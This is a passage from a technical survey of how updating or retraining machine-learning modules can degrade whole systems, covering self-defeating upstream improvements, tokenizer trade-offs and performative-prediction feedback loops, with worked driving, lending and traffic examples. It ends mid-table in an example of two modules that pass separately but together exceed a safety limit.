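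In the teddy bear case, the detector's mistake happened to hide a fault already present in the unchanged components. The developers had trained the three components individually, and the language model's preference for ordinary scenes could spoil an accurate word list from any detector. Nushi and colleagues also warn that a component tuned to suppress an earlier component's errors may fail when those errors stop, but they don't explain the teddy bear case this way.

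On average, better detection helped. Workers found 57.8% of the original captions satisfactory, and correcting the detected objects raised this to 69.1%. Correcting the detected activities lowered it to 57.1%, partly because the language model could not always form sensible sentences from the corrected verbs. For example, one caption described a woman "holding an office". However, a drop this small could be chance. Correcting both gave 68.0%, slightly less than correcting the objects alone.

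The gains from correcting each component were also nearly additive. Separate corrections to the detector, the language model and the reranker gained 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 percentage points, a total of 27.5, and all the corrections together gained 29.1. The entanglement shows mainly in individual pictures, including some whose captions were satisfactory until the detector improved. An average can hide such reversals, and a safety case may depend on them.

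### Improvements that survive retraining as losses

Nushi and colleagues left the later components unchanged, so one might hope that retraining them would turn every upstream improvement into a gain. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, show that this hope is mistaken. They consider systems in which outputs flow only downstream, and in which each model has its own fixed test. An engineer replaces an upstream model v by v′, then retrains a downstream model w on the new outputs with the same learning algorithm, producing w′. The update is a self-defeating improvement if

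ℓᵥ(v′) < ℓᵥ(v), but ℓ_w(w′) > ℓ_w(w) for at least one downstream model w,

where ℓ is a model's loss on its own test, and lower is better.

To find out how this can happen, Wu and colleagues split the downstream model's loss into parts. Let R be the expected downstream loss. Let w* be the best predictor that anyone could build from the original data, and w† the best one that has to work with v's outputs. Let w_H be the best within the family of models that the developers use, such as linear classifiers, and w the model that training actually produces. Then

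R(w) − R(w*) = [R(w†) − R(w*)] + [R(w_H) − R(w†)] + [R(w) − R(w_H)].

The three brackets are the upstream error, the downstream approximation error and the downstream estimation error. The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation always holds. If an update raises the downstream loss, at least one bracket must have grown.

Upstream error grows when v′ discards information that the downstream task needs. Suppose v converts photographs into vectors that separate cats from dogs, and w uses those vectors to distinguish dog breeds. A new v′ may separate cats from dogs better by giving all dogs nearly the same vector. This improves the score of v′ on its own task, but retraining w will not recover the breeds from those vectors alone.

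Approximation error grows when the upstream output still contains the necessary information but w has too simple a form to use it. Wu and colleagues give an example in which v predicts points on a plane and w separates two classes with a straight line. The points predicted by v′ are closer to their true positions, but the boundary between the classes is now curved. Estimation error grows when w could represent the right answer but there is too little data to learn it. In their example, w can use curved boundaries but has only six training points, enough for the simple boundary under v but too few for the more complicated one under v′.

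### Errors that used to cancel

When a system has two upstream models, u and v, the best version of v depends on u. Wu and colleagues therefore separate out a compatibility error, the part of the upstream error that arises because v is not the best match for the current u. Updating u can increase this error even if v does not change.

Suppose the camera and radar models' distance errors are always equal and opposite. Each model is typically wrong by 1 metre, but their average is exactly right. The camera team then halves its model's typical error to 0.5 metres, and the remaining errors are unrelated to the radar's. Even with the best retrained weights, 80% camera and 20% radar, the combined estimate now has a typical error of √(0.8² × 0.5² + 0.2² × 1²), or about 0.45 metres, up from zero.

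An improvement can also make one model redundant. In one example from Wu and colleagues, the new u′ makes exactly the same predictions as v, so w loses the extra information that u provided. They acknowledge that their drawn examples may seem contrived, but point out that real training targets are often related. For example, one model may predict whether a person will click on an advertisement and another whether the person will buy the product, which can happen only after a click.

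Sculley and colleagues had described the same risk for ensembles, whose accuracy often depends on their members making different mistakes. In the earlier example, the camera and lidar detectors miss pedestrians independently, and their joint miss rate is 0.01%. Suppose an update halves the camera detector's miss rate from 1% to 0.5%, but the lidar detector also misses every pedestrian the camera detector still misses. The joint miss rate is then 0.5%, fifty times the original rate.

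### A better depth model and worse detectors

Wu and colleagues tested their argument on KITTI, a driving dataset recorded with a pair of cameras. One model estimates each pixel's disparity, which is how far the same point shifts between the left and right images. A fixed formula turns disparity into depth, producing a three-dimensional cloud of points. Two other models use the cloud and the images to detect cars and pedestrians.

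They trained the original disparity model to minimise errors in depth and the new one to minimise errors in disparity. Depth is a constant divided by disparity, so a given error in disparity produces an error in depth that grows roughly with the square of the distance. A disparity error that shifts a point by 10 centimetres at 10 metres would shift it by about 1.6 metres at 40 metres. Switching from depth to disparity therefore moves the emphasis in training from distant points towards nearby ones.

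Wu and colleagues measured this model by its average disparity error, which fell from 1.28 to 1.21. They then trained two detectors, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, anew on each version's output and scored them by average precision for three-dimensional boxes, where higher is better.

| Detector and training data | Original disparity model | New disparity model |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
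| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians at all distances, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians at all distances, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |
| Pedestrians within 20 metres, Point-RCNN | 30.53 | 34.20 |
| Pedestrians within 20 metres, Frustum PointNet | 44.10 | 46.14 |

Car detection got worse because most cars are fairly far away. The new model reduced the disparity error within 20 metres from 1.32 to 1.21, but beyond that distance the error rose from about 1.1 to 1.2. Judging from the averages, roughly four fifths of the measured pixels lay within 20 metres, so the model's own score still improved overall. Wu and colleagues attribute the damage to upstream error, since the new model is less accurate at the distances where the car detector needs accuracy.

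The pedestrian results need a different explanation, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new disparity model is better. Point-RCNN still lost almost seven points. Frustum PointNet's score for three-dimensional boxes hardly changed, but its score for locating pedestrians on a map viewed from above fell from 50.49 to 48.29. Wu and colleagues attribute these drops to training the detectors on pedestrians at every distance. In their view, the new model's noisier point clouds for distant pedestrians made it harder for the detectors to learn the shape of pedestrians in general, including nearby ones.

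They checked this by removing all pedestrians beyond 20 metres from the detectors' training data. Both detector designs then scored higher with the new disparity model than with the original. The new model had improved the information about nearby pedestrians, but the noisy distant examples had kept the detectors from using it. The error therefore lay in the downstream approximation or estimation terms.

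This is less impressive as a repair. Point-RCNN's best 3D score is still 34.42, which it reaches with the original disparity model and the full training data. With the new disparity model and training data limited to nearby pedestrians, it reaches 34.20, so the comparison reversed largely because the smaller training set hurt the original combination. A car also needs to detect pedestrians more than 20 metres away.

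The car results are also modest, at about one point for each design, and the table gives one score per combination with no spread across repeated training runs. Still, they agree in direction, both in three dimensions and from above. The new model was an improvement only by the chosen measure, and it might have failed a test in metres of depth. But a team can choose the right measure only if it knows who uses its output and for what, and here the car and pedestrian detectors needed accuracy at different distances.

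When Wu and colleagues supplied the true disparities instead, Point-RCNN's score rose to 68.06 for cars and 55.19 for pedestrians, so a large enough upstream improvement does help. The danger comes from ordinary releases that are slightly better on average but worse in some area another team depends on.

### The same pattern in image generators

Better evidence comes from image generation, where researchers can train many combinations of components and compare them. A latent diffusion model has two main learned parts. An autoencoder, also called a tokenizer, compresses pictures into grids of vectors and turns grids back into pictures. A diffusion model then learns to produce new grids. Engineers usually judge the tokenizer by how faithfully it reconstructs pictures.

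In *Reconstruction vs. Generation*, Yao, Yang and Wang (2025) lengthened the vectors and trained a generator from scratch for each tokenizer, always for 80 passes through the same dataset. The scores below are Fréchet inception distances, which measure how much a set of images differs statistically from real ones, so lower is better.

| Numbers per vector | Reconstruction | Generation, smaller generator | Generation, larger generator |
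|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.43 | 21.20 | 8.80 |
| 32 | 0.24 | 31.90 | 11.20 |
| 64 | 0.18 | 45.81 | 16.51 |

Reconstruction improved at every step while generation got worse. The longer vectors keep more of the picture, so an ideal generator should lose nothing by using them. But real generators have limited size and training, so most of the damage is in the approximation and estimation terms. This fits the finding that a larger generator narrows the gap between vectors of 16 and 32 numbers, although the gap was still noticeable at 1.6 billion parameters.

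The most effective remedy was a change upstream, where Yao and colleagues trained the tokenizer to produce vectors that also resembled those of an existing vision model. With 32 numbers per vector, the reconstruction score was then 0.33 and the two generation scores were 19.93 and 8.40, all better than the original tokenizer's scores with 16. With 64 numbers, the change helped a great deal but did not restore generation to the level achieved with the shortest vectors.

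The pattern extends beyond one family of tokenizers. In *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) took 13 published tokenizers and trained new generators for them. On three standard measures, better reconstruction went with worse generation, with correlations between about −0.7 and −0.85. On the measure that Yao and colleagues used, the correlation was weak and not statistically significant, so that score did not predict how good the generator would be. The tokenizers differed in size, design and training, which makes it hard to isolate a cause. Xu and colleagues suggest that accurate reconstruction favours giving each picture a vector far from the others, while a generator makes new pictures from vectors that lie between known ones. If the space between them is empty, the new picture shows nothing recognisable.

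This conflict does not always arise. *RecTok* (2025) reports that generation keeps improving as the vectors get longer, provided the tokenizer's training takes generation into account. *RoAR-VAE* (2026) improves both reconstruction and generation over an earlier tokenizer trained mainly for reconstruction. According to *Lens* (2026), researchers have begun to test tokenizers by how well they serve the generator, and some now train for both objectives jointly.

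### Private conventions from joint training

Joint training removes the mismatch between one module's objective and the next module's needs, but it makes the modules harder to separate. In the earlier notation, a perception module p and a policy π turn an observation o into the action π(p(o)). Let M be any invertible matrix, such as one that shuffles the positions in the vector. Replace p by a module that applies M to its output, and π by one that first undoes M. The pair behaves exactly as before:

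π(M⁻¹(M p(o))) = π(p(o)).

If the networks can represent these versions, the training loss is the same for all of them. Each training run therefore produces its own convention for what the numbers mean, and a p from one run may be useless to a π from another, even though both original pairs work perfectly.

In 2014 Yosinski, Clune, Bengio and Lipson found signs of such dependence inside a single network, in *How Transferable Are Features in Deep Neural Networks?* They took a trained image classifier, froze its lower layers, and retrained the upper layers from random values on the same task. When the split fell in the middle of the network, the retrained network performed worse than the original. The paper attributes this to fragile co-adaptation, meaning that neighbouring layers had adapted to each other in ways the upper layers could not relearn alone. Performance recovered when the lower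 layers were allowed to train along with the upper ones.

The cooperative card game Hanabi is a more vivid example. Players see everyone's cards except their own and may give only a few restricted hints. Agents trained by playing with copies of themselves invent conventions, such as using a hint about red cards to mean "play your newest card". They score close to the maximum with their usual partners but often very badly in cross-play, where researchers pair agents from separate training runs, because each agent follows conventions the other never learned. *Other-Play* (2020), by Hu, Lerer and colleagues, reduced the problem by randomly relabelling the colours during training, so that agents could not rely on arbitrary conventions tied to a particular colour.

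Later work found that many of these conventions differ less than the failures suggest. Li and colleagues report that Bansal and colleagues joined two independently trained networks of the same design through a learned linear layer, and that the combination could perform about as well as the originals, as expected from the algebra when two conventions differ only by a matrix. Li and colleagues replaced a driving system's perception encoder and recovered most of the system's performance with a small translator. *LatBridge* (2026) studies language-model agents that exchange internal vectors instead of text. It finds that after a model is replaced, the messages still contain some of the information needed for the task, and the losses come mainly from mismatched representations and from how well the receiving agent can use the translated vectors.

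However, a translator is also a learned module with its own data and errors, and it can restore only what the new module still represents. Someone must also train a translator for each new pair, so the result gives no assurance that modules that were not trained together will work together without one.

Combining different models can also cause problems when they communicate through text and were never trained together. *AI Agents for Photonic Integrated Circuit Design Automation* (2025) describes a workflow in which different language models handled successive stages of designing an optical chip. Mixing models improved the first stage, which extracts the required parts from a description, but not the overall success rate. The next stage, which selects components, did worse than in any workflow that used a single model throughout. The suggested reason is that one model's output may not have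 the structure that another model handles best. The weights were fixed, so the failure came from how the models were combined, but there were few trials and the evidence is largely anecdotal.

### Does retraining solve the problem?

Retraining the downstream modules solves many cases. A module that had learned to correct a badly calibrated score can learn the new calibration, and a cascade can learn new corrections. Wu and colleagues agree that upstream improvements often help downstream models.

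In the remaining cases, the remedy depends on which error has grown. Retraining with the same method and data cannot recover information that the upstream model has discarded or enlarge a model family that is too simple. A larger model or more data may reduce approximation and estimation error, though either takes more resources. In one of Li and colleagues' driving tests, retraining the whole downstream policy from scratch barely helped, but adding a small translator did, so the new vectors evidently contained information that the retrained policy had failed to learn to use.

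Every module that uses the changed outputs must also be retrained, including undeclared consumers, and until then it runs on inputs it was not fitted to. Each retrained module is a new version that requires renewed safety evidence, and its changed outputs may disturb the next module downstream.

End-to-end training goes further and adjusts the upstream model to improve the final result. This answers the objection that a component's own test may reward the wrong thing, and the jointly trained tokenizers suggest that it can work. But Wu and colleagues list practical obstacles in large systems. A cloud provider may own the upstream model, or the training data may be stored in different data centres. A personalisation model may need an update every few hours, but retraining a large language model that often would be impractical. Some components, such as decision trees, do not provide the gradients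 that ordinary joint training needs. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* describes the same lack of gradients in systems that connect language models to tools, where researchers use substitutes such as written feedback from another language model. *Optimas* (2025) instead gives each component a local reward and learns to align that reward with the performance of the whole system, because individually well-optimised components may still work poorly together.

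Even where joint training is possible, the consumers may need different things from the upstream model. In the KITTI experiment, the car detector needed accurate distant points and the pedestrian test rewarded accurate nearby ones, so a jointly trained disparity model would have to trade accuracy at one range for accuracy at the other. Some upstream models have hundreds or thousands of consumers, and somebody would have to decide how much weight each one gets. It is hard to make that decision safely from average losses, since a rarely used consumer may be responsible for stopping the car.

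Despite these risks, replacing one module at a time can be useful. *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (2026), which draws on twelve months of running such systems at a large company, reports that swapping one model while keeping the others fixed greatly sped up improvement, because teams could isolate the effect of each change. The company also had to monitor the whole pipeline, because measurements of individual models, such as error rates and response times, had failed to reveal problems in the combined system.

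## When a model is retrained on data its own outputs have shaped

In a one-way pipeline, an update affects only the modules downstream of it. But most pipelines also have a feedback loop in which people and other systems act on a model's outputs, their actions leave records, and the team trains the next version on those records. A single model can then change its own training data, even if nobody updates any other module.

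Sculley and colleagues distinguish direct feedback loops from hidden ones. In a direct loop, a model influences the selection of its own future training data. For example, a model that chooses advertisements gets click data only for the ones it chose. Showing some advertisements at random, or shielding part of the data from the model's influence, reduces the problem. In a hidden loop, two systems influence each other only through the world. One system might select the products on a web page while another selects the reviews beside them. Improving the product system changes how visitors click on the reviews, and the review system learns from those clicks. The two systems can belong to different companies. For example, a bug in one investment firm's market model may change what another firm's model buys.

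Such systems exchange no messages, so neither team will find the connection in its own code. Other researchers also use "hidden" for an unrecorded loop that involves only one model. All these loops are harder to notice when they act slowly, for instance because a team seldom retrains its model.

### Where a loop enters

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts feedback loops by the stage of the process that a decision changes. It checks the scheme against 24 papers on automated decisions about people.

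| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system | People whose accents a speech recogniser handles badly give up on it, so later versions learn from everyone else |
| Individual | The people themselves | Recommended news shifts a reader's opinions |
| Feature | The measurements of people | Repaying an approved loan raises the borrower's credit score |
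| Outcome | The event that the model predicts | A forecast of default leads to a higher interest rate, which makes default likelier |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | A bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them |

Several loops can operate at once, and lending may involve all five. People may also respond strategically, for example by opening extra credit lines to look more creditworthy. A driving stack can have similar loops. If engineers choose footage to label based on what the current detector found, the pedestrians it missed are less likely to reach the next training set.

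Engineers call a loop positive if it amplifies disturbances and negative if it dampens them, but other writers use the same words for good and bad effects. Pagan and colleagues prefer to ask whether the system settles, and whether it settles somewhere desirable. The loop's sign doesn't determine either, since a positive loop can level off and a negative one can oscillate.

### Data that depend on the model

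Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, put such loops into mathematical form. They describe a model by its parameters θ, a list of numbers. In ordinary machine learning, the data come from one fixed distribution. Here they come from D(θ), the distribution that results when people act on the predictions of model θ. Perdomo and colleagues call D the distribution map, and the developers usually don't know it. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on an example z, its performative risk is its expected loss on the data that its own use produces:

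PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Repeated risk minimisation is an idealised form of retraining. At each round, the team deploys θₜ, collects unlimited data from D(θₜ), and finds the model that fits those data best:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ).

A model is performatively stable if this procedure returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

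Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, but the same formulas can describe a bank. Suppose that 70% of borrowers in a risky trade and 30% in a safe trade would default if the bank treated everyone alike. The bank's model forecasts a default rate of 0.5 + θ for the risky trade and 0.5 − θ for the safe one. The bank charges more interest when the forecast is higher, which makes default more likely, so the true default rates become 0.7 + 0.2θ and 0.3 − 0.2θ.

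The first model fits the old data exactly, with θ = 0.2. Once the bank uses it, 74% of the risky group default instead of 70%. Retraining gives θ = 0.24, then 0.248, and so on towards 0.25. At 0.25, the model forecasts that 75% of the risky group will default, and 75% do, so it is stable.

The optimal model has θ = 1/3. It forecasts an 83% default rate for the risky group, but only about 77% default. The exaggerated forecasts push the two groups' default rates further apart, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict. The model's mean squared error is therefore 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model.

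Stability is much easier to check than optimality, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. The bank can test for stability by retraining on the data from one deployed model. To show that a model is optimal, the bank would have to compare every possible model, evaluating each on the data it would produce.

### When retraining settles

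The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives a condition under which retraining reaches a stable point. It uses three constants:

- Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move when the model changes. If two models differ by a distance r in their parameters, their data distributions differ by at most εr. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that data points must travel to turn one distribution into the other.
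- Smoothness, β, limits how much a change in the data affects training. Moving an example by one unit changes the gradient of the loss, which tells the training algorithm how to adjust the parameters, by at most β.
- Strong convexity, γ, is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. The larger γ is, the harder it is for a change in the data to shift the best model.

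If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable point, and repeated retraining converges to it from any starting model.

The proof compares two models, θ and φ. Their data differ by at most ε‖θ − φ‖, so the gradients that the two datasets produce differ by at most βε‖θ − φ‖. Because the loss curves by at least γ, a difference of that size can shift the minimum by at most the same amount divided by γ. If G(θ) is the model that retraining produces from the data of θ, then

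‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − φ‖.

When εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together. If φ is the stable point, each round multiplies the model's distance from it by at most εβ/γ. In the loan example this ratio is 0.2, and the distance from 0.25 fell from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that no faster rate holds in general for this procedure under the same assumptions.

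Every condition is necessary. Suppose θ lies between −1 and 1, the loss is yθ, and the outcome y equals εθ. The loss is linear in θ, so it has no curvature and isn't strongly convex. The stable point is 0, but retraining from any other start jumps between 1 and −1 forever, for any positive ε, however small. In ordinary learning, strong convexity mostly affects how quickly training finds the best model, but here it can determine whether retraining settles at all.

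Real modules may struggle to meet these conditions. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its parameters, so the theorem doesn't directly cover most detectors or language models. It also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whatever people experienced before. This assumption fails if drivers remember last month's bad forecasts and stop trusting new ones. Even where the assumptions hold, a team would need an upper bound on ε, and comparing the data from a few deployed models gives only an estimated lower bound.

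### A forecast that never settles

Perdomo and colleagues also describe a loop with no stable point. The model outputs a single number θ between 0 and 1. The outcome y is 0 if θ is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise, and the model's loss is (y − θ)².

A traffic app could behave this way. Let θ be its forecast of the chance of a jam on a bypass. If θ ≥ 1/2, drivers avoid the bypass and it stays clear. If θ < 1/2, they all take the bypass and it jams. Suppose the app starts with a forecast of 1. The bypass stays clear, so the retrained model forecasts 0. Everyone then takes the bypass, it jams, and the next model forecasts 1. The forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 without end, and each is as wrong as possible, with a loss of 1.

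The optimal forecast is 1/2, with a loss of 1/4. But retraining never stays there, because a forecast of 1/2 keeps the road clear, and the next model, trained on those data, forecasts 0.

No forecast for the bypass comes true because the outcome changes suddenly at 1/2. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, recall a result that economists reached in the 1950s. If the outcome varies continuously with a published forecast, at least one forecast comes true after publication. On a square plot of outcome against forecast, an unbroken curve from the left side to the right must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal. The curve for the bypass jumps over the diagonal at 1/2.

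Such jumps are common because people and programs often act on thresholds. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite schools in Wisconsin, where students get extra help if their predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Their actual chance of graduating therefore jumps at that cutoff. A planner's confidence cutoff can cause the same kind of jump.

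### Results for stronger feedback

When εβ/γ exceeds 1, a stable point may still exist, but even methods more sophisticated than plain retraining are unlikely to find it efficiently in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding even an approximately stable model becomes PPAD-hard when the ratio is slightly above 1. The problem is then as hard as computing Nash equilibria in general games, for which researchers expect no efficient algorithm. The result holds even for a quadratic loss and data that shift linearly with the model. Developers can lower the ratio by penalizing large parameters, which increases γ, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this can eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

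Khorsandi and colleagues raised the threshold slightly, from 1 to about 1.155, by training each model on the average of the last two datasets instead of the latest one. They used a related framework that measures changes in the data differently and requires the loss to be strongly convex in the model's predictions instead of its parameters. Squared error meets this requirement even for a neural network, but the proof also needs the set of possible prediction functions to be convex.

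Farina and Perdomo avoid the threshold by letting developers choose at random among several models. They consider no-regret algorithms, whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. A random choice among the models that such an algorithm has produced is approximately stable for any distribution map, meaning that no single model would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the data that this random choice produces.

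Retraining on all past data is one such algorithm when the loss is strongly convex. In the bypass example, its forecasts are 1, 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on, approaching 1/2 instead of alternating between 0 and 1.

The original method could require many deployments. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reduces the number to roughly d log(1/δ) for a convex loss, where d is the number of parameters and δ is the permitted error. The paper also proves that, at high accuracy, no method can do much better in the worst case. This is practical for a small scoring model, but with a million parameters the formula still gives more than a million deployments. If the original conditions hold and εβ/γ is at most 1, developers can average the parameters of the mixture to get a single stable model.

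*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) applies the theory to methods that give a set of possible answers meant to contain the truth with a chosen frequency. For models with continuous parameters, its guarantee for repeated retraining still requires the ratio to be below 1, an old condition that some other recent results avoid.

Random mixtures also complicate safety assurance because the guarantee concerns average loss, so one model in the mixture may be much worse than the rest. An assessor would need to evaluate each model the system might select, using the data that the mixture produces.

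### Errors that shrink because the records change

Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning*, follow the distribution of a model's errors, meaning the recorded values minus the predictions. Let fₜ(x) be the density of errors of size x after t steps. Each step of training, predicting and recording turns fₜ into fₜ₊₁. For a single predicted number, the theorem assumes that

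fₜ(x) ≤ ψₜ · |g(ψₜx)|,

where g is a fixed function with a finite integral and ψₜ is a number that changes over time. The right-hand side is an envelope that becomes tall and narrow as ψₜ grows, and low and wide as it shrinks.

If ψₜ grows without limit, the distribution of errors converges to Dirac's delta function, with all its probability at zero. Veprikov and colleagues call this a positive feedback loop. If ψₜ tends to zero, the errors spread without limit until any bounded interval contains almost none of the probability. Veprikov and colleagues call this limit the zero distribution, and it corresponds to error amplification, the negative mode of their model. The theorem doesn't predict from a system's design which will happen, so somebody still has to measure how ψₜ behaves.

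Experiments tested the theory on two artificial datasets of 2,000 examples each, using linear regression models. In one arrangement, the model trained on a moving window of 600 examples. Each step added a new example and dropped the oldest. With probability p, called usage, the new example carried the model's prediction plus random noise instead of the true value. The variance of this noise was s times the square of the model's recent error. The parameter s is called adherence, although a low s means that people follow the predictions closely. The experiments varied p, s and the noise in the original data.

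With p = 1 and s = 0, the errors shrank towards zero. With p = 1 and s = 3 they spread out, and with p = 0.1 and s = 0.9 they hardly changed. A rough calculation accounts for all three results. If v is the current variance of the errors and v₀ the variance of the noise in the true data, the variance after the window has been refilled is about

p·s·v + (1 − p)·v₀.

For p = 1, this triples at every refill when s = 3 and falls to zero when s = 0. For p = 0.1 and s = 0.9, it settles at about 99% of v₀.

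Veprikov and colleagues report that almost every combination of p and s tended towards one of the two limits, but the calculation suggests a more moderate outcome when true values keep arriving. For example, with p = 0.5 and s = 0, the variance should settle at half of v₀ instead of vanishing. The moving-window runs lasted only 1,400 steps, so a falling error might have levelled off above zero in a longer run. The simulations show that the mechanism works in simple models, but not how often it occurs in deployed systems.

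Shrinking errors are the more deceptive outcome, because they look like progress. When p = 1 and s = 0, every new record contains the model's own prediction. Testing on held-out records doesn't help if those records came through the same loop, because the measured error will be close to zero even if the predictions are far from the true values.

The same thing can happen to a pedestrian detector. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 people and the detector misses ten, all in wheelchairs, for a score of 99%. The team then uses the detector's own outputs to label the next test set, which contains similar scenes. The people in wheelchairs are missing from those labels, so the score rises to 100% even though the detector has not changed and still misses them.

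Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate real learning from such effects with an identity. Write Risk(θ, D) for the expected loss of model θ on data from D, and let φ be the model in use before θ. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

Risk(θ, D(φ)), called learning, measures how well the new model fits existing conditions. The bracketed term, called steering, measures how much deploying the model makes the data easier or harder to predict. In the loan example, the stable model would have a mean squared error of 0.2125 on borrowers whom the bank treated alike. Its error on the borrowers it affects is 0.1875, and steering accounts for the whole difference. A test after deployment measures only the lower error.

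### Why a stable model can be unsafe

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data from a stable model give its developers no reason to change it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a harmful medical example, in which models estimate a patient's chance of dying. If doctors respond to a high estimate by withdrawing life-saving treatment, the patient may die because of the forecast. The forecast is then recorded as correct, and a model retrained on those records learns to make the same forecast for similar patients.

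A useful model can have the opposite problem. Fybish and Susnjak also discuss models that predict which patients will soon return to hospital. When a high prediction leads to follow-up care that keeps the patient at home, the prediction looks like a false alarm in the records. If the hospital retrains the model on those records without accounting for the care, the next version may rate similar patients as low-risk, and they could lose the care that kept earlier patients well.

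A model can be stable or even optimal and still violate a safety requirement, because both definitions concern prediction loss and a safety requirement usually concerns something else. In the loan example, defaults in the risky group rise from 70% without the model to 75% with the stable model and 77% with the optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, with a strongly convex loss, the stable and optimal models differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss changes as the data move, so the two are close when feedback is weak. Fairness can also suffer. In a simulation by Pagan and colleagues, one of two groups shrank from 504 of a platform's 1,000 users to 89, and the system then stayed in that state.

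A model can settle while the conditions it predicts keep changing. When the traffic app retrains on all past data, its forecast approaches 1/2, but the bypass still alternates between clear and jammed because each small movement of the forecast across the threshold changes what all the drivers do.

Freezing the model shows which of these harms depend on retraining. If the bank fixed θ at 0.25, defaults in the risky group would stay at 75%. This harm comes from using the forecasts to set interest rates, so a closed-loop trial could have found it before release. The traffic app's forecasts swing between 1 and 0 only because the app is retrained. If its forecast were frozen at 1, the app would predict a jam every day on an empty road, and testing that version would reveal a bad forecast but no oscillation.

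## When several models are retrained on each other's effects

The bypass example had only one traffic app. Usually several apps forecast the same jam, drivers respond to all of them, and each company retrains on traffic that its rivals' forecasts helped to create. The same happens with modules in one stack if each learns from records that the others have influenced. When all the models are retrained, the group may never settle, even if each model would settle if it were the only one being retrained.

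*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extends the single-learner theory to this case. Learner i deploys a model θᵢ and receives data from Dᵢ(θ₁, …, θₙ), a distribution that depends on every deployed model. The learners may all observe the same data, as mapping apps do with travel times, or different data, as universities do when students write each application with several universities in mind. In an example from *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026), a bank tightens its approval threshold and more applicants turn to other banks, which changes the borrowers those banks learn from.

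Narang and colleagues call a problem separable when each learner's loss depends only on its own model and data, which they consider the typical case. The learners then affect each other only through the data, and each can retrain without looking at the other models.

Their convergence condition uses the ratio from the single-learner theorem, ρᵢ = εᵢβᵢ/γᵢ, which is sensitivity times smoothness divided by strong convexity. The sensitivity εᵢ now measures how far learner i's data move when any of the deployed models change, including other people's. If

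ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρₙ² < 1,

there is exactly one stable combination of models, and repeated retraining converges to it.

The squares come from Pythagoras' theorem. Suppose the deployed models, written as one long list of numbers, move by a distance r. Learner i's next model then moves by at most ρᵢr. If all the learners move at once, their moves combine like a step east and a step north, so the whole list can move by up to r√(ρ₁² + … + ρₙ²). Retraining is certain to bring any two combinations of models closer together only if that square root is below 1.

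So it is not enough for every ρᵢ to be below 1. If the ratios are equal, each must be below about 0.71 with two learners, below 0.5 with four, and below 0.1 with a hundred. A team can't tell from a ratio of 0.85 for its own module whether the group will settle.

In a stable combination, no team would change its model given the data it currently receives. Narang and colleagues contrast this with a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better even by anticipating how changing its model would alter its data. Ordinary retraining ignores a model's effect on its own data, so it finds stable combinations, which usually differ from Nash equilibria. Their paper leaves open how either compares with the best outcome for all the learners together.

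The convergence theorem also assumes unlimited data at every round. Zhang and colleagues keep the condition on the squared ratios and work out confidence intervals for models trained on finite samples. The uncertainty at each round includes uncertainty from all earlier rounds, because each model helped produce the data for the next.

### Two modules that pass separately

Suppose a car's predictor estimates how readily other drivers give way, and its planner uses those estimates to decide how assertively to merge. When the car merges assertively, other drivers brake, and the next predictor, trained on records of this, predicts that drivers will give way. Assertive merging then looks safe based on those predictions, so the next planner merges even more assertively.

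Let x be the predictor's deviation from its intended setting and y the planner's, in units chosen so that the car is unsafe if either exceeds 3. After each round of driving, both teams retrain on the latest records:

new x = 0.6x + 0.6y
new y = 0.6x + 0.6y.

This happens, for example, if both modules start at 1 and each minimises squared error on data whose average is 0.6 times its own last value plus 0.6 times the other's.

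The predictor team tests its module by freezing the planner at 1 and retraining the predictor repeatedly. The predictor settles at 1.5, since 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.5. That is half the limit, so the predictor passes. The planner passes the same test with the predictor frozen.

| Round | Deviation with the other module frozen at 1 | Deviation of each module when both retrain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
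| 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 1.44 | 2.07 |
| 5 | 1.46 | 2.49 |
| 6 | 1.48 | 2.99 |
| 7 | 1.49 | 3.58 |

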